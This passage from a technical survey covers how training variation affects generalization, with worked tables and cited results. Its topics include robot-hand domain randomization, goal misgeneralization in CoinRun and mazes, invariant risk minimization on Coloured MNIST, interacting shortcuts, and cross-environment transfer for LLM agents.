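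A policy that adapts may act on outdated information. When the researchers changed the physics mid-trial, the hand became more likely to fail than when they only erased its memory. When they disabled a joint partway through, the hand partly recovered but never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start.

### Average, worst case and regret

Once a range is fixed, designers still have to decide how to combine performance across its settings into one objective. Let *J*(π, θ) be the average reward of policy π in setting θ, let ρ be the distribution from which settings are drawn, and let *J*\*(θ) be the most that any policy could earn in setting θ. Three common objectives are:

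- **Average return:** choose π to maximise E[*J*(π, θ)], with θ drawn from ρ.
- **Worst-case return:** choose π to maximise min *J*(π, θ) over all θ.
- **Worst-case regret:** choose π to minimise max [*J*\*(θ) − *J*(π, θ)] over all θ.

With invented scores for three policies that turn a block, each objective picks a different one:

| | Normal block (80%) | Slippery block (15%) | Nearly impossible block (5%) | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
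|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 40 | 4 | | | |
| Policy A | 48 | 10 | 2 | **40.0** | 2 | 30 |
| Policy B | 40 | 34 | 1 | 37.2 | 1 | **10** |
| Policy C | 20 | 18 | 4 | 18.9 | **4** | 30 |

Ordinary domain randomization maximises the average, so it would choose A, which performs poorly with slippery blocks. The choice depends heavily on ρ. If slippery blocks replaced some normal ones and made up 24% of training instead of 15%, B would have the higher average. Designers usually choose ρ for convenience, without knowing how often each condition will occur in use.

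Maximizing the worst-case score selects C, which loses more than half the achievable score on normal blocks to gain two or three points on a block that no policy can turn well. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this because regret is the shortfall from the best policy's score in each setting, which is small where even the best policy fails. It selects B, whose largest shortfall is 10.

Regret is hard to calculate because *J*\*(θ) is usually unknown and has to be estimated, for example from the best score any policy has reached in that setting. The best policy for one setting may also rely on knowing which setting it is in. A policy that has to find this out by trial and error will have some regret however well it learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this regret objective in their maze experiments.

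The two adaptive methods do not fit neatly into these categories because both train on average reward but change ρ during training. The automatic method also requires a minimum average at each edge before it widens the range, while the active method shifts weight towards settings where the policy behaves unusually.

### What variation costs

The most obvious drawback of variation is longer training. The block-turning policy needed about three years of simulated practice to learn the task without variation and about 100 years to do equally well with it. On OpenAI's computers, these took 1.5 hours and 50 hours.

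Wide variation can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a block slips unless the hand grips it with a certain force, and gripping harder makes fine movements more difficult. If the required force varies between 3 and 4 newtons in training, a policy that cannot sense it will learn to use about 4. If the force varies between 2 and 6 newtons, the policy will learn to use about 6. It can then hold a block that needs 5 newtons, which the first policy would drop, but it will handle most blocks more clumsily than necessary. Lee (2026) includes this trade-off between robustness and precision among the practical topics for training robots in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

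Varying the training conditions made the vision network for the Rubik's cube somewhat less accurate on simulated images but far more accurate on real ones. Without variation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by an average of 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones, which is no better than guessing at random (about 126 degrees). With variation, the average error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

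Another drawback is that drawing each parameter independently produces combinations that hardly exist in reality. At the end of training, the simulated Rubik's cube could be 49 mm wide and weigh 158 grams, or 66 mm wide and weigh 36 grams. The first would be about a third denser than water, and the second about an eighth as dense as water. Training on such cubes may be wasted, although it could also teach the policy to handle effects that the simulator models badly.

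Some settings make the task impossible. In the spacecraft game, Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go as low as 6, but below about 8 the craft almost always hit the ground too fast. The active method concentrated on these settings and produced poor policies. Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem. The researchers consider it an advantage that the method exposed the bad range before anyone tried a policy on a robot. Uniform sampling would have included the same settings without revealing the problem.

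Training with variation still requires a reasonably accurate simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it important to centre the ranges of variation on realistic values. In the later project, a better model of the hand's joints and tendons raised the mean number of successes on a simplified Rubik's cube from 4.8 to 14.3, though results varied widely across the ten trials.

### When training without noise works better

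In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that agents sometimes do better when they train in conditions other than the ones they will face. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind, even when preparing for an outdoor match.

They built their own versions of three Atari games (*Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout*) and made 60 variants with different layouts, opponents and amounts of noise. To add noise, they added a random number to the probability of each possible next position, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. This allowed moves that the normal rules forbid. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones.

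One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the noise-free version. Both then played the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged results over 500 agents. In several variants of all three games, the agents trained without noise scored significantly higher (p < 0.001). The same happened in some versions of *Pac-Man* where the ghosts could teleport during the test but had moved normally during the noise-free agents' training.

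The effect did not appear everywhere. In one *Pac-Man* layout, for instance, the agents trained with noise did better. Bono and colleagues compared which combinations of position and action each group had tried during training. The noise-free agents tended to win when both groups had explored mostly the same combinations and lose when the groups had explored more differently, probably because they had missed situations that came up in the test. The relationship was fairly weak, with rank correlations of 0.43 in *Pac-Man* and 0.26 in *Pong*.

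These results are a poor guide to robot hands. The main experiments used simple learning methods that store a separate value for every position and action, so an agent cannot apply what it learns in one position to a similar one. Noise spreads the agent's experience over more positions, which may be why the agent learned less in 1,000 episodes. The researchers say they don't yet know how far their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, or to the real world. Each average also covers 500 agents, so even a small difference can be highly statistically significant.

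The experiment suggests that practising in easy conditions first can help, which fits the finding that the hand learned faster when its ranges started narrow. Automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. The experiment gives no reason to keep a misleading cue constant, because nothing in the noise-free games was designed to mislead the agents, so it did not involve a shortcut like the pneumonia classifier's.

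### Sim-to-real training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the methods OpenAI used for its robot hands, though the hands themselves are now mainly of historical interest. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains a simulated robot hand to turn a large cube, using knowledge of human hand postures to guide which movements the policy tries. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties whenever the policy does well enough. Each version trains for two billion time steps. The paper reports both how wide the ranges became and how many targets the hand reached, so it treats the amount of variation a policy can tolerate as a measure of its skill. To compare the policies fairly, it also tests them all at one fixed level of variation, where the best method reached an average of 12.3 targets in a row.

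In 2026, Jin and colleagues found that variation also helps robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. But even after training on varied scenes, the real arms failed in more than 60% of trials.

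## CoinRun, where thousands of levels shared one constant

The robot hand practised in one simulated scene whose measurements kept changing. In a video game, a program can build a whole new scene for every episode. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a game of this kind, called CoinRun, to measure how well agents cope with scenes they have not seen before. (In video games, a level is one complete course to play through, not one value of a factor.)

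The player starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right. Saws, pits and pacing monsters lie in between, and touching one is fatal. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or has used 1,000 time steps. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps.

A program builds each level from a number called a seed. It first picks one of three difficulties at random, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, and the coin is at the far right in every level.

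### How many levels it took

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They gave one further agent a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent had 256 million time steps of practice, however many levels it had. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a simple network and a deeper one:

| Training levels | Simple network: training levels | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
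|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but solved only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network's gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to about 2 at 4,000 training levels and almost vanished at 16,000. The simple network's gap narrowed too, but partly because it did worse on its training levels.

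The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In a second game, where the agent saw only the part of a maze around it, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 mazes and closed between 64,000 and 128,000. When the agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels, covering random patches of the image with random colours improved its results on new levels. The researchers compare this technique to domain randomization. Making the agent's actions more random improved the results further.

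In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, larger training sets eventually raised scores on the training levels as well. The researchers think this is because a large set contains a natural progression from easy to hard levels.

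They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one led to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These results made a good case for training on many levels, but the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they also had the coin at the far right. A score of 98% therefore showed that an agent could reach the right-hand end of an unfamiliar level, but not whether it was looking for the coin. The Procgen team had also trained agents whose view of the game was blanked out, to find out what score was trivially achievable. In CoinRun, this baseline was 5 points out of 10. Since a coin is worth 10 points, these agents got it about half the time without seeing anything.

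### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then placed the coin in a random reachable location, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

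The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

Measuring how often this happens takes care, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with the same numbers of levels and time steps, and the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 points could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. So the trained agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, and most of its successes look like accidents. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidents differently, by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less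 often when it was visible, so they may have paid it a little attention.

Running to the right and heading for the end wall would have looked the same in training. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so its policy was to go right.

The training algorithm also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly change with the presence of the coin. The critic and the part that chooses actions had each come to depend on a different constant instead of the coin.

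Training on many levels did not prevent this failure, and it may even be a precondition for it. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fail in new levels. Varied layouts teach an agent to get past obstacles anywhere, and it can then use that skill to run past the coin. Another 100,000 levels from the same generator would not have made the agent more likely to stop for the coin. Training on more environments does little to rule out a shortcut unless the factor behind that shortcut varies among them.

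### How often the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and randomizing it in more levels reduced them further.

The reward gap of 1 − *p* between running right and seeking the coin is zero while the coin is always at the end. Now suppose the coin is in a random place in a share *s* of levels, and that an agent running right still hits it in 55.5% of those, like the baseline agent in *CoinRun*. The gap becomes

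1 − *p* = *s* × (1 − 0.555)

which is about 0.009 when *s* is 2%. Seeking the coin then earns one extra coin in about 110 levels. (This is rough, because the baseline agent also missed some coins by dying.)

It is surprising that 2% was enough, given that the mouse in the corner game needed about 10%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experiment did not try shares between zero and 2%, so even less might be enough. Other things evidently matter besides the share, probably including the amount of practice and the visibility of the coin. Also, 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 different levels with the coin in an unusual place.

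The coin's position may not have to vary much during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an experiment that spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent trained on these levels could find coins anywhere.

Preventing the shortcut took more variation in a maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The mouse got better at mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because a mouse can go to the corner first and then look for the cheese, and moving the cheese around within the corner does little to discourage that strategy.

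### Letting an algorithm choose the levels

Designers who realise that the position of the coin matters can simply randomise it. Selecting levels by regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) is useful when the generator can move the coin but seldom does, and nobody has noticed that this matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods in their maze games. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, works like this:

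1. Draw new mazes from the original mixture and estimate the current policy's regret in each.
2. Keep the mazes with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. Train the policy on mazes from the store, and update their estimates.
4. Keep alternating between drawing new mazes and training on stored ones.

A mouse that always goes to the corner has low regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The rare mazes that expose the shortcut therefore take up a growing share of training, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Mazes where random walls seal off the cheese quickly drop out of the store, because no policy could do better in them. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the results with high regret.

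The researchers prove a guarantee for an idealised version of this training that training on average reward does not offer. If the policy can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and an average regret of at most ε over any mixture of those mazes, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

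The experiments varied the share of revealing mazes from 10% down to one in 100,000. Every regret-based version worked in the corner game when the share was 1%. The best version, ACCEL with exact regrets, worked in all three games at every share above zero. But calculating exact regrets required a separate program to solve each maze, and designers have no such program for most tasks.

A more practical version uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a maze as the estimate of the best achievable reward. This failed badly in the keys-and-chests game, where the mouse uses up one key to open each chest and earns a reward for each chest opened. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but it wasted time in the mazes that could reveal the shortcut, which had 10 keys and 3 chests.

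Chests were scarce in those mazes, and the agent rarely did well in them by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, the best possible score in one maze is 3, the agent usually gets 1, and its highest score so far is 1.2. The true regret is 2, but the algorithm estimates only 0.2, so it gives the maze low priority. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than choosing mazes at random.

Both methods also perform poorly when revealing mazes are very rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese, so they could make more revealing mazes from existing ones but not create the first one. In a further test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese, and it could then prevent the shortcut even when the original mixture contained no revealing mazes.

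In the original CoinRun, a regret-based search through all 4.3 billion seeds would not have found a level with the coin in the middle. Somebody would first have had to change the generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also has to be right in the rare levels. If a designer has never thought about a situation, the reward for it may be wrong, and concentrating training on that situation could then do harm.

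### When colour and shape come apart

An object's appearance can also be a hidden constant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Training had given it no reason to prefer either, since every goal had been both yellow and a diagonal line.

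Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice on a much larger scale. Each agent learned to reach an object in 8 × 8 mazes. The walls, the starting point and the object's position changed in every episode, but its colour and shape stayed the same. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals. The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve trained on one goal each, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then on another.

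The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

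Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young fitted a model of how training on one object changes the value an agent gives to others. If the agent starts without preferences, the value of another object *o*, relative to the training goal *g*, is

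(*o* · *Mg*) / (*g* · *Mg*)

where *o* and *g* list each object's features as zeros and ones, and *M* is a table of fitted similarities between features. Putting their fitted numbers into this formula gives:

| Training goal | Same shape, different colour | Same colour, different shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | blue cross, 63% | red ring, 25% |
| Red diamond | blue diamond, 42% | red ring, 47% |

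Changing the shape of the goal can change which feature the agent follows, even when the algorithm, network and colour stay the same. Designers can't safely assume that a network will prefer shape, as these agents mostly did, or colour, as the agent trained on yellow lines did. The evidence for each agent is limited, because the researchers trained it only once and used a single type of network.

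Some agents trained on two goals in turn. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When only the shape changed, from a red diamond to a red cross, the agent came to value crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger.

The reward gap is a likely explanation. An agent that already goes to red objects collects its reward in the second stage without attending to the cross, so training is unlikely to teach it about shape. Brown and Young found the same pattern on average across the pairs of goals that shared a feature. Changing the shape made the agents rely more on the colour, which had stayed the same.

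## Coloured digits and how many environments rule out a shortcut

In CoinRun, the misleading cue stayed fixed unless the designers moved the coin. Cues in real data often vary a little between sources but remain useful in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a small test of this situation, Coloured MNIST, and proposed a training method to deal with it (*Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019). In this line of work, an environment, which many researchers call a domain, is data collected under one set of conditions, such as the X-rays from one hospital.

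MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The coloured version takes three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour the image green for label 0 and red for label 1, then swap the colour in a share of the images. The share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

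The accuracy of a classifier that uses only one cue follows directly:

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 90% | 75% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% |

Across the two training environments combined, the shortcut of predicting from colour is 85% accurate, while the intended rule of predicting from shape is 75% accurate even with perfect digit reading. Using both cues doesn't help, because when they disagree, colour is correct about 1.9 times as often as shape (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). The most accurate rule for the pooled images therefore always follows colour, however many images there are.

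Training for the worst case would also favour colour, which scores at least 80% in both training environments. Training for the lowest regret would too, since no rule based on these two cues beats colour in either environment. The only evidence against colour is that its reliability differs between the environments (80% and 90%) while shape's stays the same, and pooling the images discards that evidence.

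### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses the difference between environments. It divides a model into a part Φ that extracts features from the image and a classifier *w* that turns those features into a prediction. Training may keep only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment:

minimise Σ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*, where *w* must be the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment *e*

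*R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, measured by a loss that takes the model's confidence into account. This matters because "red means 1" is the most accurate use of colour in both training environments, but the right confidence differs. A red image should get a probability of 80% for label 1 in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. A digit from 5 to 9 should get 75% in both, so a single classifier based on shape can be best in both.

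Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. The penalty grows if scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the error in some environment.

| Accuracy | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

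The 87.4% is higher than colour and shape allow, so the network had presumably memorised some of its training images. IRM was less accurate in training but far more accurate in the test. Removing the colour worked even better, but it requires knowing that colour is the problem. Someone who knew that could also recolour images at random. About 29% of the images would need random colours before shape became the more accurate cue, far more than the 2% of levels that was enough in CoinRun.

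IRM's success depends heavily on how researchers choose its settings, such as the size of the penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the test with three ways of choosing them:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
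| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The first two ways of choosing settings fail because colour also predicts the label in the images used for choosing. Settings that suppress colour lower accuracy on those images from about 85% to 75% at best, so they are not selected. IRM's advantage appeared only when the researchers had data from the reversed environment, which a designer lacks.

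*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes further variants of Coloured MNIST on which the practical version fails, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and shape is the changing one.

### Counting environments

Two environments can be enough to expose one changing cue. With several cues, a learner can combine them so that their changes cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image's colour and its border both indicate the label, and that each has the same amount of random variation everywhere. The table shows how strongly they indicate it:

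| Environment | Colour | Border | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only the first two environments, IRM would rule out colour and border separately but allow their sum, which is equally informative in both. If both cues then reversed, the sum would predict the wrong label. The third environment rules out the sum, and only a weight of zero on both cues gives the same total in all three. An environment with strengths of 1.5 and 1.5 would not have helped, because it lies halfway between the first two.

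Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while *d* spurious features relate to it differently in each environment. All of them vary around their averages according to a normal distribution. The learner sees a linear mixture of the features and has unlimited data from each of *E* environments. Apart from special cases like the halfway environment, IRM's best solution ignores the spurious features if and only if

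*E* > *d*

With *d* environments or fewer, some classifier that uses spurious features meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the intended one, so IRM selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues think *E* will rarely exceed *d* in practice, since images have many features and researchers usually have few environments.

The count can be higher than necessary when the spurious features change together. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations, which had three environments and ten spurious features, IRM recovered the right weights far more accurately than ordinary training did. A single number controlled how the environments differed, which is probably why three were enough.

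#### The comparison with designed experiments

The same arithmetic limits a designed experiment, in which *N* runs can estimate at most *N* − 1 effects because the overall average is also unknown. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, each environment gives one equation. The unknowns are the *d* weights on the spurious features and the constant that the weighted sum must equal in every environment. With *d* + 1 suitable equations, the only solution sets all *d* weights to zero.

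An engineer designing an experiment names the factors and sets their levels so that the equations are independent, but nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a collection of photographs has. Environments gathered from existing sources may differ in only a few of them. The 100,000 levels in CoinRun did not vary the coin's position, so they counted as a single environment for that factor.

The likeness also depends on the model being linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a non-linear model can use only the stable features on inputs that resemble the training environments and use the spurious ones everywhere else. Such a model looks almost perfectly invariant in training, but it is nearly always wrong in an environment far enough from all the training ones, where the spurious features' correlation with the label reverses. They conclude that it is a mistake to think of each environment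 as removing one degree of freedom from a non-linear model, and that the training environments must roughly cover the space of possible ones. Their proof shows that such a model exists and scores well on IRM's practical objective, but not that training would find it.

### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

A learner needs fewer environments if it gets more information from each. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extracts more by using the average features of every class. With *k* classes and *d* spurious dimensions, about *d*/*k* + 1 environments are enough for its method. For ten classes and 1,000 spurious dimensions, that means 101 environments instead of 1,001.

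Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduced the number to roughly the logarithm of *d*. Their algorithm looks at how features vary together (their covariances) as well as at their averages:

1. Take a small group of environments.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, within each class, are the same across the group. Discard the rest.
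3. Repeat with a new group until only as many dimensions remain as there are stable features.
4. Train a classifier on what is left.

Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so removing 1,000 of them takes about ten rounds. Each round needs new groups because a spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

The proof needs several assumptions:

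- The input is a linear mixture of the underlying features, which follow a normal distribution within each class.
- The stable features have exactly the same distribution within each class in every environment. IRM requires less, namely that the best prediction from those features stays the same.
- The covariances of the spurious features contain a fresh random component in every environment.
- The learner has unlimited data from each environment and knows how many stable dimensions there are.

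The third assumption matters a lot because it makes every new environment differ from the others in all spurious directions at once, but real hospitals may share the same scanner or the same habits of positioning patients. Chen and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, another simple algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, however many spurious features there are. They call it extremely brittle, though, because it relies on the details of the model. Even under these assumptions, IRM and ordinary training can fail with *d* environments or fewer. In a simulation with 32 spurious dimensions and between 3 and 15 environments, their new algorithm had the highest test accuracy.

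#### Environments drawn at random

These theorems require a classifier to work even in the worst environment. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) requires only that it do reasonably well in nearly all future environments drawn at random from the same source as the training environments. The paper assumes that at least one available classifier does reasonably well in every environment from that source.

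The number of environments a learner must see depends on how freely a classifier can succeed in some environments while failing in others. A set of hospitals is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some available classifier does well throughout the first part and badly throughout the second. Results from some hospitals in a shattered set therefore cannot be used to predict results in the others. The size of the largest shattered set determines the number of environments needed, up to logarithmic factors. This result does not require linearity or any particular relation between environments. The largest shattered set can be small even for a complicated family of classifiers, provided the environments are similar.

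Dwork and colleagues' learner minimises the worst error among the environments it has seen, because a low average error can hide failures in individual environments. With coloured digits, such a learner would rely on shape once its sample included a reversed environment. If 5% of environments were reversed, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the source never produced reversed environments, the guarantee would not cover them.

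### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training on pooled data. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, each from several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using unused images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

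This is partly because they did ordinary training well. They used a larger network than most earlier researchers, tuned it carefully, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images in most collections. On four collections, their ordinary training had a higher average than the best published result for any method. The random changes to the images also vary nuisance factors, so the comparison does not show that such variation is useless.

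DomainBed is also better evidence about unfamiliar styles than about shortcuts. In six of its seven datasets, a change of environment (from photographs to cartoons, for example) alters how the images look but probably not how their features relate to the right answer. Coloured MNIST is the exception, and IRM had a large advantage there, but only when settings were chosen using the test environment.

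Later comparisons found similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training, and some did significantly worse. The alternative that came closest, ERM++, gained at most 0.8 percentage points on average, which could be chance.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a case where pooling is provably not the best choice, because the same input calls for different predictions in different environments. A model can do better by using information about which environment it is in. With coloured digits, a classifier that knew the colours were reversed could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what they indicate, compared with 75% from shape. This is the opposite of IRM's approach, and it works only if the information reveals how the new environment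 differs.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on others. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and UrbanCars, an image dataset where both the background and a second object are misleading cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the model may switch to a shortcut nobody has identified.

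Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. The model gives each cue a weight of log(*u*/(1 − *u*)), where *u* is the probability that the cue is right, and predicts by weighted vote. Covering a shortcut means randomising it in all the training images, which reduces its weight to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car itself indicates the label with 90% reliability, the background with 95% and the second object with 80%. Their weights are about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. The table shows the total vote for the right answer when the car is a correct guide, so a negative number is a mistake:

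| Misleading cues in the image | Nothing covered | Object covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Background | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Object | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Covering the object makes the model fail on images where only the background misleads, because the object and the car together had outweighed the background, and the car alone does not. A benchmark could therefore show a larger failure on misleading backgrounds even though the model gives the background the same weight as before.

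Alavi proves that, in this model, covering another shortcut never makes the worst row worse. Full coverage is not always necessary. Covering the background alone makes every row positive, because the car then outweighs the one remaining shortcut. Designers who cannot cover every shortcut should therefore cover the strongest ones first.

In simulations of the linear model, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. When Alavi randomised the shortcuts in only half the training images, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so the exact rule depends on editing all the images. Deep networks trained on real images showed the same general pattern. How shortcuts interact in larger models is less clear, and *MiMu* (2025), which addresses several shortcuts in transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), lists this as an open question.

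Randomising a shortcut can also introduce errors. Designers increasingly use generative models to replace backgrounds or remove watermarks, and an automatic checker to reject edits that damage the relevant content. If the checker misses some damaging edits, the car becomes a less reliable cue in training. In the example with the background covered, the car can be damaged in up to 12.5% of the edited images before the object can outweigh it. Covering the object as well raises the limit to 50%.

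The tolerance can be far lower if the uncovered shortcut is never wrong in training. In one of Alavi's simulations with noiseless data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples cut accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. To fit that example, the model had to follow the shortcut against the evidence it was meant to use. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance. Alavi also recommends stopping training early and having people check a sample of the accepted edits.

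## The action list in BabyAI and how to test what an agent depends on

Designers can guard against a shortcut only if they know the model might use it. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes an action as text, and reads the result. It does this through a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory handling and control logic that connect the model to the task. The agent could come to depend on any regular feature of its harness or environment, so there are many possible shortcuts.

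Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, suspected one such feature. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The agents shop on a simulated website (WebShop), answer questions with a search engine (SearchQA), craft items from Minecraft (TextCraft), do household chores (ALFWorld) or find and pick up objects on a grid (BabyAI). The table shows average scores out of 100 for a model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers:

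| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

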